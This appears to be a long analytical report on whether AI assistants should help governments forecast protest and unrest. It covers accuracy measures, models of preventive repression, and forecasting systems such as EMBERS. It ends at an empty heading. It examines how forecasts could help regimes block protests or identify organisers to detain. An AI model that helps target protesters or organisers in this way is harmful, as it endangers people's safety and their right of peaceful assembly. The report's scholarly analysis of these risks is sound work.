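# Should AI assistants help governments forecast protest and political unrest?

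## What it means to forecast protest, and how accuracy is measured

A protest forecast is a prediction that people will protest in a stated place and period. Intelligence agencies and political scientists have worked on such forecasts for decades, mostly with statistical models that specialists built for the purpose. General-purpose language models can now do much of the same work for anyone who asks. Here, "AI assistant" means such a model, whether people use it in conversation, through software or as an agent that carries out tasks. The question in this report is whether developers should let governments use AI assistants to forecast protest and political unrest, and if so, on what conditions.

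Suppose a ministry asks an assistant where protests over fuel prices are likely next month. Many ministries have reason to ask in late 2026, because war in Iran has pushed oil above $100 a barrel. *Skyrocketing fuel prices spark protests around the globe* (Kent and Humayun, 2026) reports that a rise of roughly 40% in the price of diesel set off the largest demonstrations in Syria since the Assad regime fell. Holding prices down is risky too, because subsidies add to public debt. *Rising Fuel Prices Set Off Anger and Protests Around the World* (Cave, 2026) describes governments across Asia weighing the risk of unrest against the risk of more debt. A ministry that knew where anger was highest could delay a price increase or compensate the people it would hurt most, as the Philippines has done by offering public transport drivers one-time payments of about $80.

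The same list of towns would help a police commander. *Kenya* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that police deployed heavily in Nairobi on 26 October, after the energy regulator's latest price review, and arrested several protesters. *Hundreds protest fuel price hikes, demand release of detained activists in CAR* (Agbo, 2026) describes a November fuel protest in the Central African Republic where the crowd also wanted the authorities to free five activists held since an earlier demonstration. The ministry's question is therefore a dual-use request, meaning that the answer could serve either protection or repression, and its wording may not show which. A developer's main written tool for handling such requests is its usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with its models.

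### Forecasting, monitoring and coding

Forecasting protest means predicting it before it happens, monitoring means following protests already under way, and coding means turning reports of past events into structured records. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* is a monitoring tool and makes no predictions. Its September 2026 update lists over 107 significant antigovernment protests in more than 57 countries during the previous twelve months, with the trigger for each. Researchers are studying language models in all three roles. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) deals with coding, *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) with monitoring in West Africa, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) with prediction. Success in one role is weak evidence of success in another. For example, a model that labels news stories about protests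 accurately may still forecast poorly, because it has to make a forecast before there is a story to read.

Forecasts made during an uprising should be treated separately from forecasts of when unrest will start. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used machine learning to predict the next day's protest activity during the 2024 revolt, and its best model accounted for about 65% of the variation on days outside its training data. That is a respectable result for predicting how existing unrest will continue. The ministry also wants to know when unrest will start, which is usually harder to predict because there are no protests from the day before to extrapolate from.

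The onset of a protest is easier to forecast if someone has announced it. *EMBERS at 4 years*, by Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, describes a forecasting system for Latin America and observes that organisers who want thousands of people to turn up have to publish a time and a place. Forecasting these protests is largely a matter of finding the announcement. Other protests have a known cause but an unknown date, because they depend on a trigger. The fuel protests of September 2026 included both kinds. According to Cave, Portuguese drivers organised their convoys mainly on social media. Public posts could therefore have revealed the convoys in advance. Syrians were in the streets a few hours after their government announced a price rise, so the most useful information there was the date of the price announcement, which the government already knew.

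### Places, people and clients

The area and period a forecast covers largely determine what a client can do with it. Some forecasts predict unrest by country and year. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) summarises work by Hlatshwayo and Redl, who trained models on hundreds of socioeconomic indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. They found that past unrest, food price inflation and mobile phone penetration were the most robust predictors. A finance ministry or a development bank can plan around a forecast like that, but it would not help police decide which square to close on Saturday. The EMBERS system that Muthiah and colleagues describe made forecasts by city and day, which is detailed enough for that decision.

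Both of these are place-level forecasts, which concern a country, district or city and name no person. A person-level forecast is a score or prediction about whether a named or identifiable person will protest or cause trouble. Psychiatry and criminal justice have long used something similar for violence, and *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) reviews models that assign risk scores to individuals. In practice, a place-level product can end up naming individuals. EMBERS generated a short English summary to go with its alerts, and Muthiah and colleagues print one for a protest forecast in Caracas in February 2014. It lists the opposition politician Leopoldo López among the "major players".

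Security agencies have provided much of the funding for forecasting unrest. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for EMBERS, and the CIA funded an older project called the Political Instability Task Force. *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026) reports that French police are testing AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots. Companies also buy warnings. Crisis24, a risk management firm, sells security alerts to clients planning travel and other business, and many of these alerts flag protests in advance. Aid agencies and insurers also have uses for early warnings, which are forecasts of violence or instability issued so that others can reduce the harm to people.

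An AI assistant could help any of these clients at nearly every stage. For the ministry with the fuel question, it could read local news and public posts in several languages, pick out calls to protest, and work out which date "next Saturday" refers to and which town "the square" is in. It could estimate a probability for each district, or write the code for a statistical model that does so from past events. Then it could summarise the results for officials and draft a plan of response. EMBERS needed a collection of purpose-built programs for reading, dating, modelling and summarising. A client's purpose is most likely to show in the draft plan, which could be a schedule of fuel subsidies or a list of organisers to detain, but the work before that stage can be identical.

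### Prevention and suppression: two episodes in Zimbabwe

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between preventing a protest and repressing one already under way, and opens with an example of each from Zimbabwe. In March 2011, the authorities had indications that the opposition planned to march against the government, so they mobilised riot police and arrested organisers. No march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds in Harare and beat protesters in front of cameras.

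The 2011 episode is an example of preventive repression, which is state action that stops dissent before it appears. Besides arresting organisers, a government can close public spaces, cancel events, cut off the internet or station police where it expects people to gather. Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that on 19 February police arrested 45 people at a meeting where activists had watched a video of the uprisings in North Africa and the Middle East. Six of them faced treason charges and spent three weeks in custody, and they told their lawyers they had been beaten and tortured.

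It is harder to establish what the arrests achieved. The Mail & Guardian reported that the call for a million-citizen march had gone out on Facebook, and that nobody had gathered at the Harare park the organisers had named by mid-morning on the day. It saw no unusual security deployment in the city that day, though a local newspaper had reported soldiers in armoured troop carriers in the townships the day before. Other parks, normally busy, were largely empty, apparently because people feared getting caught up in trouble. Fear may well have kept marchers at home, but the online appeal may also never have had much of a following, and the empty park is consistent with both explanations.

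Suppression is state action against a protest already under way, such as beatings or mass arrests, and it leaves much more evidence. Human Rights Watch (2018) had people on the streets of Harare on 1 August who saw soldiers beating anyone in sight. Police confirmed six deaths. A witness said that one of the dead, Sylvia Maposa, had taken no part in the protest and was on her way home from work when a soldier shot her in the back. The BBC's *Zimbabwe army used 'unjustifiable' force in post-election clashes* reports that an inquiry later found the army's force "unjustifiable" but also blamed some opposition figures for inciting violence.

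Advance knowledge matters more for preventing a protest than for suppressing one already under way. Soldiers can attack a crowd that nobody predicted, but a government that wants to arrest the organisers first has to know, or believe, that a march is coming. Accuracy measures how often such beliefs would be right.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose protests occur on 50 of 1,000 city-days (for example, 100 cities over ten days). The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event happens, is then 5%. Suppose also that a forecasting system has a recall of 80%, meaning it issues a warning before 80% of the protests, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning it also issues a warning on 10% of the city-days without a protest.

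| | Protest | No protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event. Here it is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so about seven warnings in ten are wrong. The false-alarm rate is only 10% because it is the share of the 950 quiet days that had a warning, but that still produces 95 false warnings, more than the number of protests. People new to this arithmetic often mistake the false-alarm rate for the share of warnings that are false.

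If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If protests occurred on only 1% of city-days, the system, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. If they occurred on 20% of city-days, precision would be 67%. Precision measured in a country during a year of frequent protests is therefore a poor guide to precision where protests are rare.

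The percentage of correct answers is misleading for rare events. The system in the table is right on 895 days out of 1,000, but one that never issued a warning would be right on 950.

Most systems produce a score or a probability, and someone then chooses the level at which it becomes a warning. A lower threshold catches more protests but raises more false alarms. Muthiah and colleagues found that some analysts wanted high recall and would sift the warnings themselves, while others wanted fewer, more precise warnings. The right threshold depends on the consequences of an error and who bears them. A relief agency that prepares clinics on all 135 days with warnings and needs them on 40 has spent money on 95 days when they weren't needed. A police force that closes the main square on all 135 days has closed it needlessly on 95 and obstructed people's right of peaceful assembly on the other 40.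 Higher precision would reduce the needless closures but would not prevent the obstruction of protests that do occur.

Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, computing it means pairing each of the 50 protest days with each of the 950 quiet days and counting how often the protest day had the higher score. If the system gave only a yes or a no, and ties counted as half, its AUC would be 0.85, even though 70% of its warnings are wrong. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what happens when somebody acts on the warnings. Studies of rare events therefore often add a measure built from precision and recall. *Predicting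 acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) explains that the large number of correctly predicted non-events cannot inflate such a measure.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecast probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Forecasting the base rate of 5% for every city-day would score 0.0475. Treating each warning in the table as a 100% forecast and each day without a warning as a 0% forecast gives 0.105, which is more than twice as bad. If the system instead forecast 30% on days with a warning and about 1% on the rest, it would score 0.038 and beat the base rate. A Brier score near zero may therefore reflect only the rarity of the event, so it needs to be compared with the score for forecasting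 the base rate every time.

Lead time is the time between a warning and either the event or the first news report of it, depending on the study. Muthiah and colleagues use the news report. In their example, a warning sent on 3 March 2013 predicted a protest in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. They matched it to a protest in Matinhos, about 85 km away, that took place on 8 March and was first reported on 9 March. The warning therefore had a lead time of six days, and it received partial credit for being close on date and place. Under this rule, a warning sent after a protest had begun could still count if it came before the first news report. Precision and recall also depend on how close researchers decide a prediction must be to count as a hit.

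Lead time also limits what a client can do. Six days is enough to move police or ambulances, or to open talks with a transport union. Redesigning a fuel subsidy probably takes longer, which is why the ministry in the example asked about next month.

All of these measures compare a forecast with what happened, but a government that acts on the forecast may change what happens. A forecast of the Harare march of March 2011 would have counted as a false alarm whether the arrests had stopped the march or nobody had planned to come.

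## Theory: what a forecast changes for a government and its opponents

### Why uprisings surprise people

In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Sixteen months later he fled into exile. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) shows that people much closer to events did no better. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. That spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, had told close associates that the Shah would suppress it. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April.

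Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, each person chooses which side to support in public by weighing the rewards of belonging to a side, which grow with its size, against the discomfort of professing a view they don't hold. Nobody considers the effect on who governs, because one person's support has almost no effect on it. A government that most people privately hate can therefore have wide support in public. If a small event slightly enlarges the opposition, the people who most dislike pretending switch sides, which makes switching more attractive to those who dislike pretending a little less, and so on. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable because anyone can list the grievances behind it, but most of those grievances were hidden until it happened.

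The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already described this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first starts protesting, the second joins after seeing one protester, the third after seeing two, and soon all ten are in the street. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would protest alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of how angry people were would barely distinguish the two groups. Similarly, data on food prices or unemployment may show where many people are discontented, but not which of two equally discontented towns will erupt in protest.

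Cascades may be less fragile than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that people in Granovetter's model join at exactly their threshold and never before it. They reran the model with a little randomness, so that each person's chance of joining rose smoothly as the crowd grew and reached 50% at their threshold. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, even when people departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time, because someone would join early and fill the gap that would otherwise have stopped the cascade. Randomness could also start a protest in a group where nobody was willing to go first. These simulations contain no data on real protests, but they weaken the claim that small accidents must defeat any forecast. They don't address preference falsification, which remains a problem for forecasts based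 on public posts because those posts show only what people are willing to say in public.

### When a regime blocks protest

Cascade models also leave out the government. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, object that a state with loyal security forces can usually disperse a crowd while it is still small, so a cascade that grows is one the government has allowed to grow. The model by Andirin and colleagues puts the government's decision at the centre. It works in four steps:

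1. Citizens either have a grievance or they don't. If they do, they want to protest, but only in company, and only the opposition can bring them together.
2. The opposition announces a protest publicly, plans one in secret, or does nothing. Announcing is free. Secrecy takes costly effort, and the regime doesn't know how costly.
3. The regime sees any announcement, sometimes learns of the grievance, and picks up clues about secret plans. From these it estimates *p*, the probability that a protest will happen if it does not interfere.
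4. The regime decides whether to block the protest, for instance by closing a square or cutting off the internet. Blocking costs it *c*, and a protest would cost it *L*.

The regime loses *pL* on average if it leaves the square open, so it blocks it when *pL* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

The opposition can work this out too. If blocking a protest would harm the regime more than the protest itself, the regime never blocks, and the opposition may as well announce its plans. Otherwise an announcement is useless, because the regime would learn of the protest and block it. The opposition then plans in secret only if the benefit of a protest, multiplied by the chance of escaping notice, exceeds the burden of secrecy. If it expects to be discovered, it plans nothing, and the regime has nothing to block.

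The protests that still take place are therefore the ones the regime thought unlikely. If its cutoff is 0.3, it acts to prevent every protest it considers more than 30% likely. Anyone else with the same information, or less, will find the remaining protests just as hard to foresee. After the planned 2011 march in Zimbabwe did not take place, the political scientist John Makumbe said that when protest did come, "the state structure will be caught napping". Andirin and colleagues use this reasoning to build an index of preventive repression, treating a lack of advance warnings as a sign of it. The number of protests would not measure preventive repression, because a country with protests on half of all days might have a tolerant government and an opposition that only sometimes tries to protest, or a strict government and an opposition that is good at keeping its plans secret.

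### What a forecast does to the decision: an illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regime loses 30 units each day it blocks protest and 100 units each day a protest goes ahead, so its cutoff is 0.3. Protests would occur on 20 of every 100 days, and at first the regime cannot tell which days those are. It therefore gives every day a protest probability of 0.2, which is below the cutoff, and never blocks. All 20 protests go ahead, and the regime loses 2,000 units.

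Now give the regime a forecast that sorts the days into two groups, with probabilities of 0.6 and about 0.067.

| Forecast | Days | Protests if nobody interferes | Regime's response | Protests that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | Blocks | 0 |
| 0.067 | 75 | 5 | Does nothing | 5 |

The regime blocks protest on a quarter of all days and stops three-quarters of the protests. On 10 of the 25 blocked days, nobody would have protested anyway. Its costs fall to 1,250, with 750 from blocking and 500 from the five protests it missed. It has become more repressive, though its attitude to dissent hasn't changed, because it can now identify days on which blocking costs less, on average, than not blocking.

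An outside auditor would measure the forecast's precision and recall as zero, because none of its 25 warnings came before a protest and all five protests came on days without a warning. Greater accuracy would not help the protesters. With a perfect forecast, the regime would block 20 days, none of them needlessly, and there would be no protests.

A forecast can also allow more protests. If protests would occur on 40% of days, a regime with no forecast blocks the square every day, since 0.4 is above the cutoff. If a forecast puts the probability at 0.7 for half the days and 0.1 for the other half, the regime opens the square on the 0.1 days, and five protests go ahead in every hundred days instead of none. However accurate a forecast is, it changes what the regime does only if it moves the regime's estimate across the cutoff.

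All of this assumes that blocking always works, as the basic model of Andirin and colleagues does, though a more general version of their model relaxes that assumption. If blocking stopped only half of the protests it targeted, the probability that it was needed would have to be twice as high to justify it, and the cutoff would rise to 0.6. The regime in the table would then have no reason to block even on its high-risk days. The example also holds the opposition's behaviour fixed. In the full model, better detection discourages some secret planning, and an opposition that loses protests because it posted about them has good reason to stop posting. A system that depends on public calls to protest would then lose its best source of information where the government acts on that information most.

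### When prevention deters and when it backfires

Blocking a square makes a protest there impossible. Arrests and searches are also meant to deter people from protesting, and theorists disagree about when they do. In *Preemptive Repression*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2019) model a small group of dissidents who can set off a protest only if all of them take part. Security forces make random checks, and anyone they catch preparing drops out. Each dissident can invest in countermeasures that defeat the checks. More checks make countermeasures more useful to each dissident, but also make it more likely that someone else will be caught, in which case the protest fails and the investment is wasted.

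De Jaegher and Hoyer find that the effect of extra checks depends on how much dissidents stand to gain from protest. When the gains are large, extra checks lead dissidents to invest less in countermeasures and make protest less likely, but when the gains are small, extra checks backfire. One might expect the opposite, since people with the most at stake seem the hardest to deter. In the model, both short-sighted and far-sighted governments keep checks low when they would backfire. When checks would deter protest, only a far-sighted government keeps them high for long enough to benefit. It is unclear how far these results apply to forecasting, because the checks in the model are random and a forecast lets police target them.

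Zhukov (2022) argues in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* that low and moderate levels of government violence increase opposition activity and only extreme levels reduce it. He finds support for this in data from Chechnya and from conflicts in 71 countries. This evidence applies only loosely to protest because it comes from rebellions, where the violence is much worse than closing a square. A government's knowledge alone may also have mixed effects. Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them, but that surveillance can also help them coordinate against the government when they have access to public information.

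Slantchev and Matush ask why a ruler with reliable security forces would ever give up preventive repression, as several communist governments in Eastern Europe did in 1989. Their answer depends on the ruler's supporters. The model has two citizens whose loyalties nobody else can see. The ruler chooses how difficult to make political action of any kind, for supporters as well as opponents, because a ban on assembly also stops loyal rallies. He stays in office unless somebody acts against him. If an opponent acts and the other citizen stays at home, the ruler falls peacefully. If the other citizen defends him, there is a conflict, which the ruler may win.

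Supporters have little reason to act while the ruler looks safe, and repression gives them even less. Severe repression keeps nearly everyone at home, which suits the ruler. Moderate repression is the worst for him because it keeps supporters at home while committed opponents still turn out. He therefore does best either to repress as hard as he can or to abandon preventive repression and bet that the danger to his rule will bring his supporters out.

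Under their formulas, with the values they use to illustrate a strong regime that wins 85% of conflicts, a ruler survives about 69% of the time if he reduces what opponents lose by acting to almost nothing. If he raises that loss to 0.4 of what the most extreme opponent would gain from his fall, he survives only about 58% of the time. He would have to raise it to about 0.55 to do as well by repressing as by opening up. A small change in capacity can therefore produce a large change in policy. By helping police know where to be, forecasts could increase what protesters lose without the police hiring anyone, and a ruler who had been better off tolerating opposition might find that he no longer was.

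### The case for informing governments

The discussion so far treats the forecast as an aid to repression. Muthiah and colleagues, who built the EMBERS forecasting system, make the opposite case, starting with what protest does for a society. Governments have to choose between policies and often don't know how much people care about each. In elections, voters judge several years of government and rarely decide on one issue. Opinion polls show what people prefer but are a poor guide to how strongly they feel, since answering takes little effort. Organising or joining a protest takes time and effort and exposes people to identification, so it is better evidence of what matters to them.

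Protest can show a government that people have a grievance, but workers lose hours, police have to manage crowds and traffic, and a handful of violent people can endanger marchers and bystanders. If a forecast revealed the grievance earlier, the government could address it before the protest, as the ministry worried about fuel prices might do by offering compensation. Organisers might then cancel, or fewer people might come, and those who still wanted to march would keep their right to do so.

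The argument extends to dictatorships. Muthiah and colleagues observe that, in models of authoritarian decision-making, dictatorships that could have accommodated a transition collapse instead because they lack credible information about what citizens really feel. A ruler who learned in time how unpopular he was might negotiate. The paper lists eight Latin American countries, including Brazil, Chile and Mexico, where authoritarian regimes negotiated transitions to democracy without a civil war. On this view, withholding forecasts from a dictator could make a violent ending more likely. Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse a forecasting system.

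Other theorists also assume that autocrats are short of information and value it. Slantchev and Matush describe work by Lorentzen, who argues that authoritarian governments allow small local protests to learn about discontent, then buy off the harmless ones and repress the dangerous ones. If that is right, forecasts could give such governments some of the same knowledge without their having to allow protests.

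### Would rulers use the information to make concessions?

The blocking model does not include the option of meeting a grievance, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the regime in the worked example could avert a protest with a concession costing 25. Without a forecast it would do nothing, since a protest with a probability of 0.2 costs it only 20 on average. With the forecast, it would make the concession on high-risk days, because blocking costs 30. So the EMBERS team is right that better information can make a concession worthwhile. But if the concession cost 35, the regime would respond to the same forecast by closing the square. These figures may understate the case for concessions, because a concession can settle a grievance permanently, while a government that closes the square may have to do so again the next week.

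The claim about dictatorships is harder to defend. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a ruler who doesn't know whether he is popular and must decide whether to mobilise his security forces. He and the opposition see the same public signs of support, which are less reliable the more repressive the regime is. If the signs are bad, both sides know he is unpopular, so he mobilises, the opposition stays at home, and he survives. A ruler falls when he mistakes false applause for real support and does not mobilise. The paper's example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, who looked shocked when a crowd in Bucharest jeered him in late 1989 and was dead within four days. An accurate private forecast would have led the ruler in the model to mobilise. The model gives him no option to negotiate, so it cannot show that he would have refused to, but it does show that information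 alone gives him no reason to negotiate if mobilising is available and reliable.

Better information can even make concessions rarer. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) models a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from everyone else and so has to spread benefits widely to head off an uprising. Digital surveillance identifies the radicals, so the dictator can repress them and spend less on the rest of the population. That targeting requires information about individuals, which a forecast for a whole district does not provide. The EMBERS team's case is therefore stronger for forecasts that identify which grievance is growing and where than for forecasts that list likely leaders.

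A government also has to know what kind of discontent it faces. Slantchev and Matush criticise Lorentzen's model for assuming that rulers can tell a harmless protest from a revolt. In 1989 Bulgaria's communist government allowed an environmental movement, Ecoglasnost, to organise and hold rallies because it seemed safer than a human rights movement. Ecoglasnost became the core of that autumn's anti-government protests. A ruler who remembers such cases may treat a forecast of a protest about river pollution as a forecast of revolt.

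Muthiah and colleagues value protest as a signal because taking part requires some sacrifice, but many of the posts that a forecasting system uses take almost no effort to write. If a ministry paid compensation wherever online anger pointed to unrest, every group with a claim on the budget would have a reason to threaten unrest online. Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, instead makes discontent look weaker than it is. This distortion is probably worst in harsh dictatorships, where the transition argument depends on reliable forecasts.

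Muthiah and colleagues respond to the risk of abuse by calling for transparent and accountable democratic systems, and they reject any attempt at "outlawing science". The worked example gives this some support. If courts and a free press raised the cost of blocking from 30 to 70, the cutoff would rise to 0.7, and the regime would no longer close the square on a forecast of 0.6. It would do better to make a concession costing 35. Andirin and colleagues model a regime that can also suppress a protest once it has begun. Raising the cost of prevention makes suppression more likely, because more protests go ahead. Raising only the cost of suppression, for example with sanctions on governments that shoot demonstrators, makes the regime more inclined to prevent protests from starting.

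## Statistical forecasting systems: tests on past data and in live use

A forecast changes what a government does only if it separates likely protest days from unlikely ones well enough to act on. Researchers have tested real systems in two ways. In a test on past data, they train a model on earlier years and compare its forecasts with known outcomes from later years. In a live test, they issue forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Tests on past data are cheaper and easier to run, but hindsight can bias them because researchers can choose inputs, thresholds and baselines after the events.

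### Forecasts a year ahead

Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021), in *Forecasting Social Unrest*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, applied their year-ahead model to 125 countries with data from 1996 to 2020. It was right about two-thirds of the time. If it was right about two-thirds of the years with unrest and two-thirds of the years without, and unrest broke out in one year in ten, only about 18% of its warnings would be correct. That may be good enough for deciding which countries an economist should look at more closely, but it is weak grounds for doing anything to the people who live there. Past unrest was among the strongest predictors, so some of the model's success must come from forecasting more unrest in countries that had already had it.

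In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) forecast campaigns that have at least 1,000 participants, last at least a week and demand fundamental changes to a country's regime. They trained eight algorithms, and five combinations of them, on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on data from 2009 to 2012. The best models reached an AUC of 0.978 for armed conflict but only 0.829 for unarmed conflict, the category that includes mass protest. An earlier attempt to forecast unarmed conflict had reached about 0.75, so better algorithms helped, but they did not close the gap with armed conflict. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari suspect that the variables researchers use to explain nonviolent movements are less informative.

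It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from predicting onsets. The test counts every year of a campaign as a separate case, so a four-year civil war counts as four cases, and only the first is an onset. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari warn that models that use the previous year's conflict as an input often predict onsets poorly, and the AUCs above come from models without that input. But those models still use counts of the previous year's political events, which can reflect a conflict already in progress. The strongest predictor of armed conflict was a score for how well a government protects human rights, which is probably already poor in a country at war.

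The test period included the Arab uprisings of 2011, when seven countries in the region with enough data for a forecast had a mainly unarmed conflict. The model gave Morocco a 97.5% probability of such a conflict and Egypt 50.7%. It gave the other five (Tunisia, Syria, Jordan, Bahrain and Iran) less than 0.5% each. Someone relying on it would have expected an uprising in Egypt but not in Tunisia, where the wave began. The model also gave Egypt a high probability for 2012. This counts as a mistake because the dataset places that year between two campaigns, even though Egyptians kept protesting against the interim military government.

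Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari ask whether a dictator could use such a model to crush an opposition before it rose. They think the worry does not yet apply directly, partly because the model makes no claims about what causes an uprising. This is not very reassuring, since a ruler trying to prevent an uprising needs to know it is coming and may not care why. A better reason is that a forecast for a whole country over a whole year is too coarse to guide the police.

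A model can also score well at this scale without being able to predict when instability will start. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.95 on data from 2000 to 2023, in which about 11% of country-years had an instability event. The main predictors were population, income per head, the quality of governance and the volatility of inflation, most of which change slowly. A model that gave Somalia a high score and Norway a low one every year would rank most pairs of cases correctly, even though its scores would contain no information about timing.

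### Roadblocks in Bolivia, up to a week ahead

Forecasts over shorter periods have to get the timing right. *From Seasonality to Semantics* tests forecasts of whether social conflict would block any of six major Bolivian highways on each of the next seven days. It covers 1,762 days, from August 2021 to June 2026. The researchers retrained their models over time, using only information available at each point. Their main model combined a seasonal pattern with news headlines, converted by software into lists of numbers representing their meaning.

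Roadblocks occurred in Bolivia on about 41% of the days. The table compares the main model with three simpler forecasts. Lower Brier scores are better, and the base-rate row follows from the 41% figure.

| Forecast | AUC, 1 day ahead | Brier, 1 day ahead | AUC, 7 days ahead | Brier, 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate every day | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| Seasonal pattern only | 0.628 | 0.247 | 0.604 | 0.258 |
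| Past roadblocks only | 0.704 | 0.223 | 0.606 | 0.252 |
| Seasonal pattern and news | 0.677 | 0.220 | 0.578 | 0.239 |

One day ahead, the news model had a Brier score of 0.220, about 11% better than the seasonal model's 0.247. But forecasting the base rate of 41% every day would also have beaten the seasonal model. Compared with that constant forecast, the news model was about 9% better one day ahead and only about 1% better a week ahead.

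A model that used only the dates of past roadblocks ranked the next day's risk better than the news model did. The researchers explain this by persistence, meaning that a road blocked today is much more likely than usual to be blocked tomorrow. A good part of the skill in next-day forecasts is therefore skill at predicting that roadblocks will continue. The study has no separate score for predicting when they start, but the forecasts from its longest quiet spell give some indication. There were no roadblocks for 41 days in November and December 2024, yet the news model's next-day forecasts for those days still averaged about 40%, almost exactly the long-run rate and only 8 points below the average on days with roadblocks (48%).

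At the researchers' preferred warning threshold for next-day forecasts, the news model had 51% precision and 78% recall. Warning every day would have given 41% precision and 100% recall. The researchers chose the threshold using the same days on which they scored it, so the model would probably do a little worse in live use. Raising the threshold to 60% increased precision to 66%, but the model then missed four in five roadblocks.

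The system is modestly useful to a haulage company deciding whether to reroute a heavy load, but of little use to the police. More than 90% of the headlines did not name a route, so the researchers could only forecast roadblocks for the six highways taken together. They state that nobody should use the system to criminalise protest, though for now the lack of locations probably does more to prevent this than their statement.

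### EMBERS: a live test in ten countries

EMBERS forecast the locations of protests and was tested in live use. A team from universities and companies, led from Virginia Tech, began sending its forecasts in November 2012. They covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded the work and set the scoring criteria, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, scored the forecasts. MITRE's analysts compiled a monthly list of protests from each country's main newspapers, without the EMBERS team's involvement. The system emailed each warning before the newspapers reported the event, so no one could revise it in hindsight.

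The best-known earlier system was ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which typically made forecasts by country and month for events such as rebellions, insurgencies and international crises. EMBERS used ICEWS's event records as one of its inputs but forecast protests by city and day. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, in *‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS*, describe five models that ran side by side:

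- The planned-protest model looked for announcements of future protests in news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook.
- A volume model counted protest-related words and combined the counts with data such as exchange rates and the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location.
- A third model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march" and learned new ones from the tweets that contained them. In Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
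- A cascade model measured how calls to action spread from one Twitter user to the next.
- A baseline model assumed that frequent kinds of protest from the previous three months would happen again.

A final stage merged duplicates, filled in missing details and dropped warnings with low predicted scores. It also rewrote some warnings. If a model predicted an unlikely combination of place, group and cause, this stage could replace the city with a nearby one where such protests had been more common. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but it makes the onset of protest harder to forecast, because a town's first protest looks improbable based on past data.

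Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason, whether there would be violence, and a probability. MITRE's scoring gave up to one point each for the date, the place, the group and the type of event. In the Curitiba example, where the matched protest took place two days earlier than predicted and 85 km away, the warning earned:

- 1 point for the group, since both records said "education".
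- 0.66 for the type of event. The system was right that there would be unrest and that it would be non-violent, but wrong about the reason, which was housing and not wages.
- 0.71 for the date, which is 1 − 2/7, because each day of error cost a seventh of a point.
- 0.72 for the place, which is 1 − 84.5/300, because the score fell to zero at 300 km.

The total was 3.09 out of 4. Muthiah and colleagues compare the system's results with IARPA's targets over three years. Each cell in this table gives the target, then the result. The probability score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

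| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Mean lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Mean quality (out of 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Mean probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

By month 36, about seven in eight warnings matched a protest, and about four in five protests had a matching warning. Every year, the system easily beat the lead-time target but missed the quality target.

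### What counted as a hit

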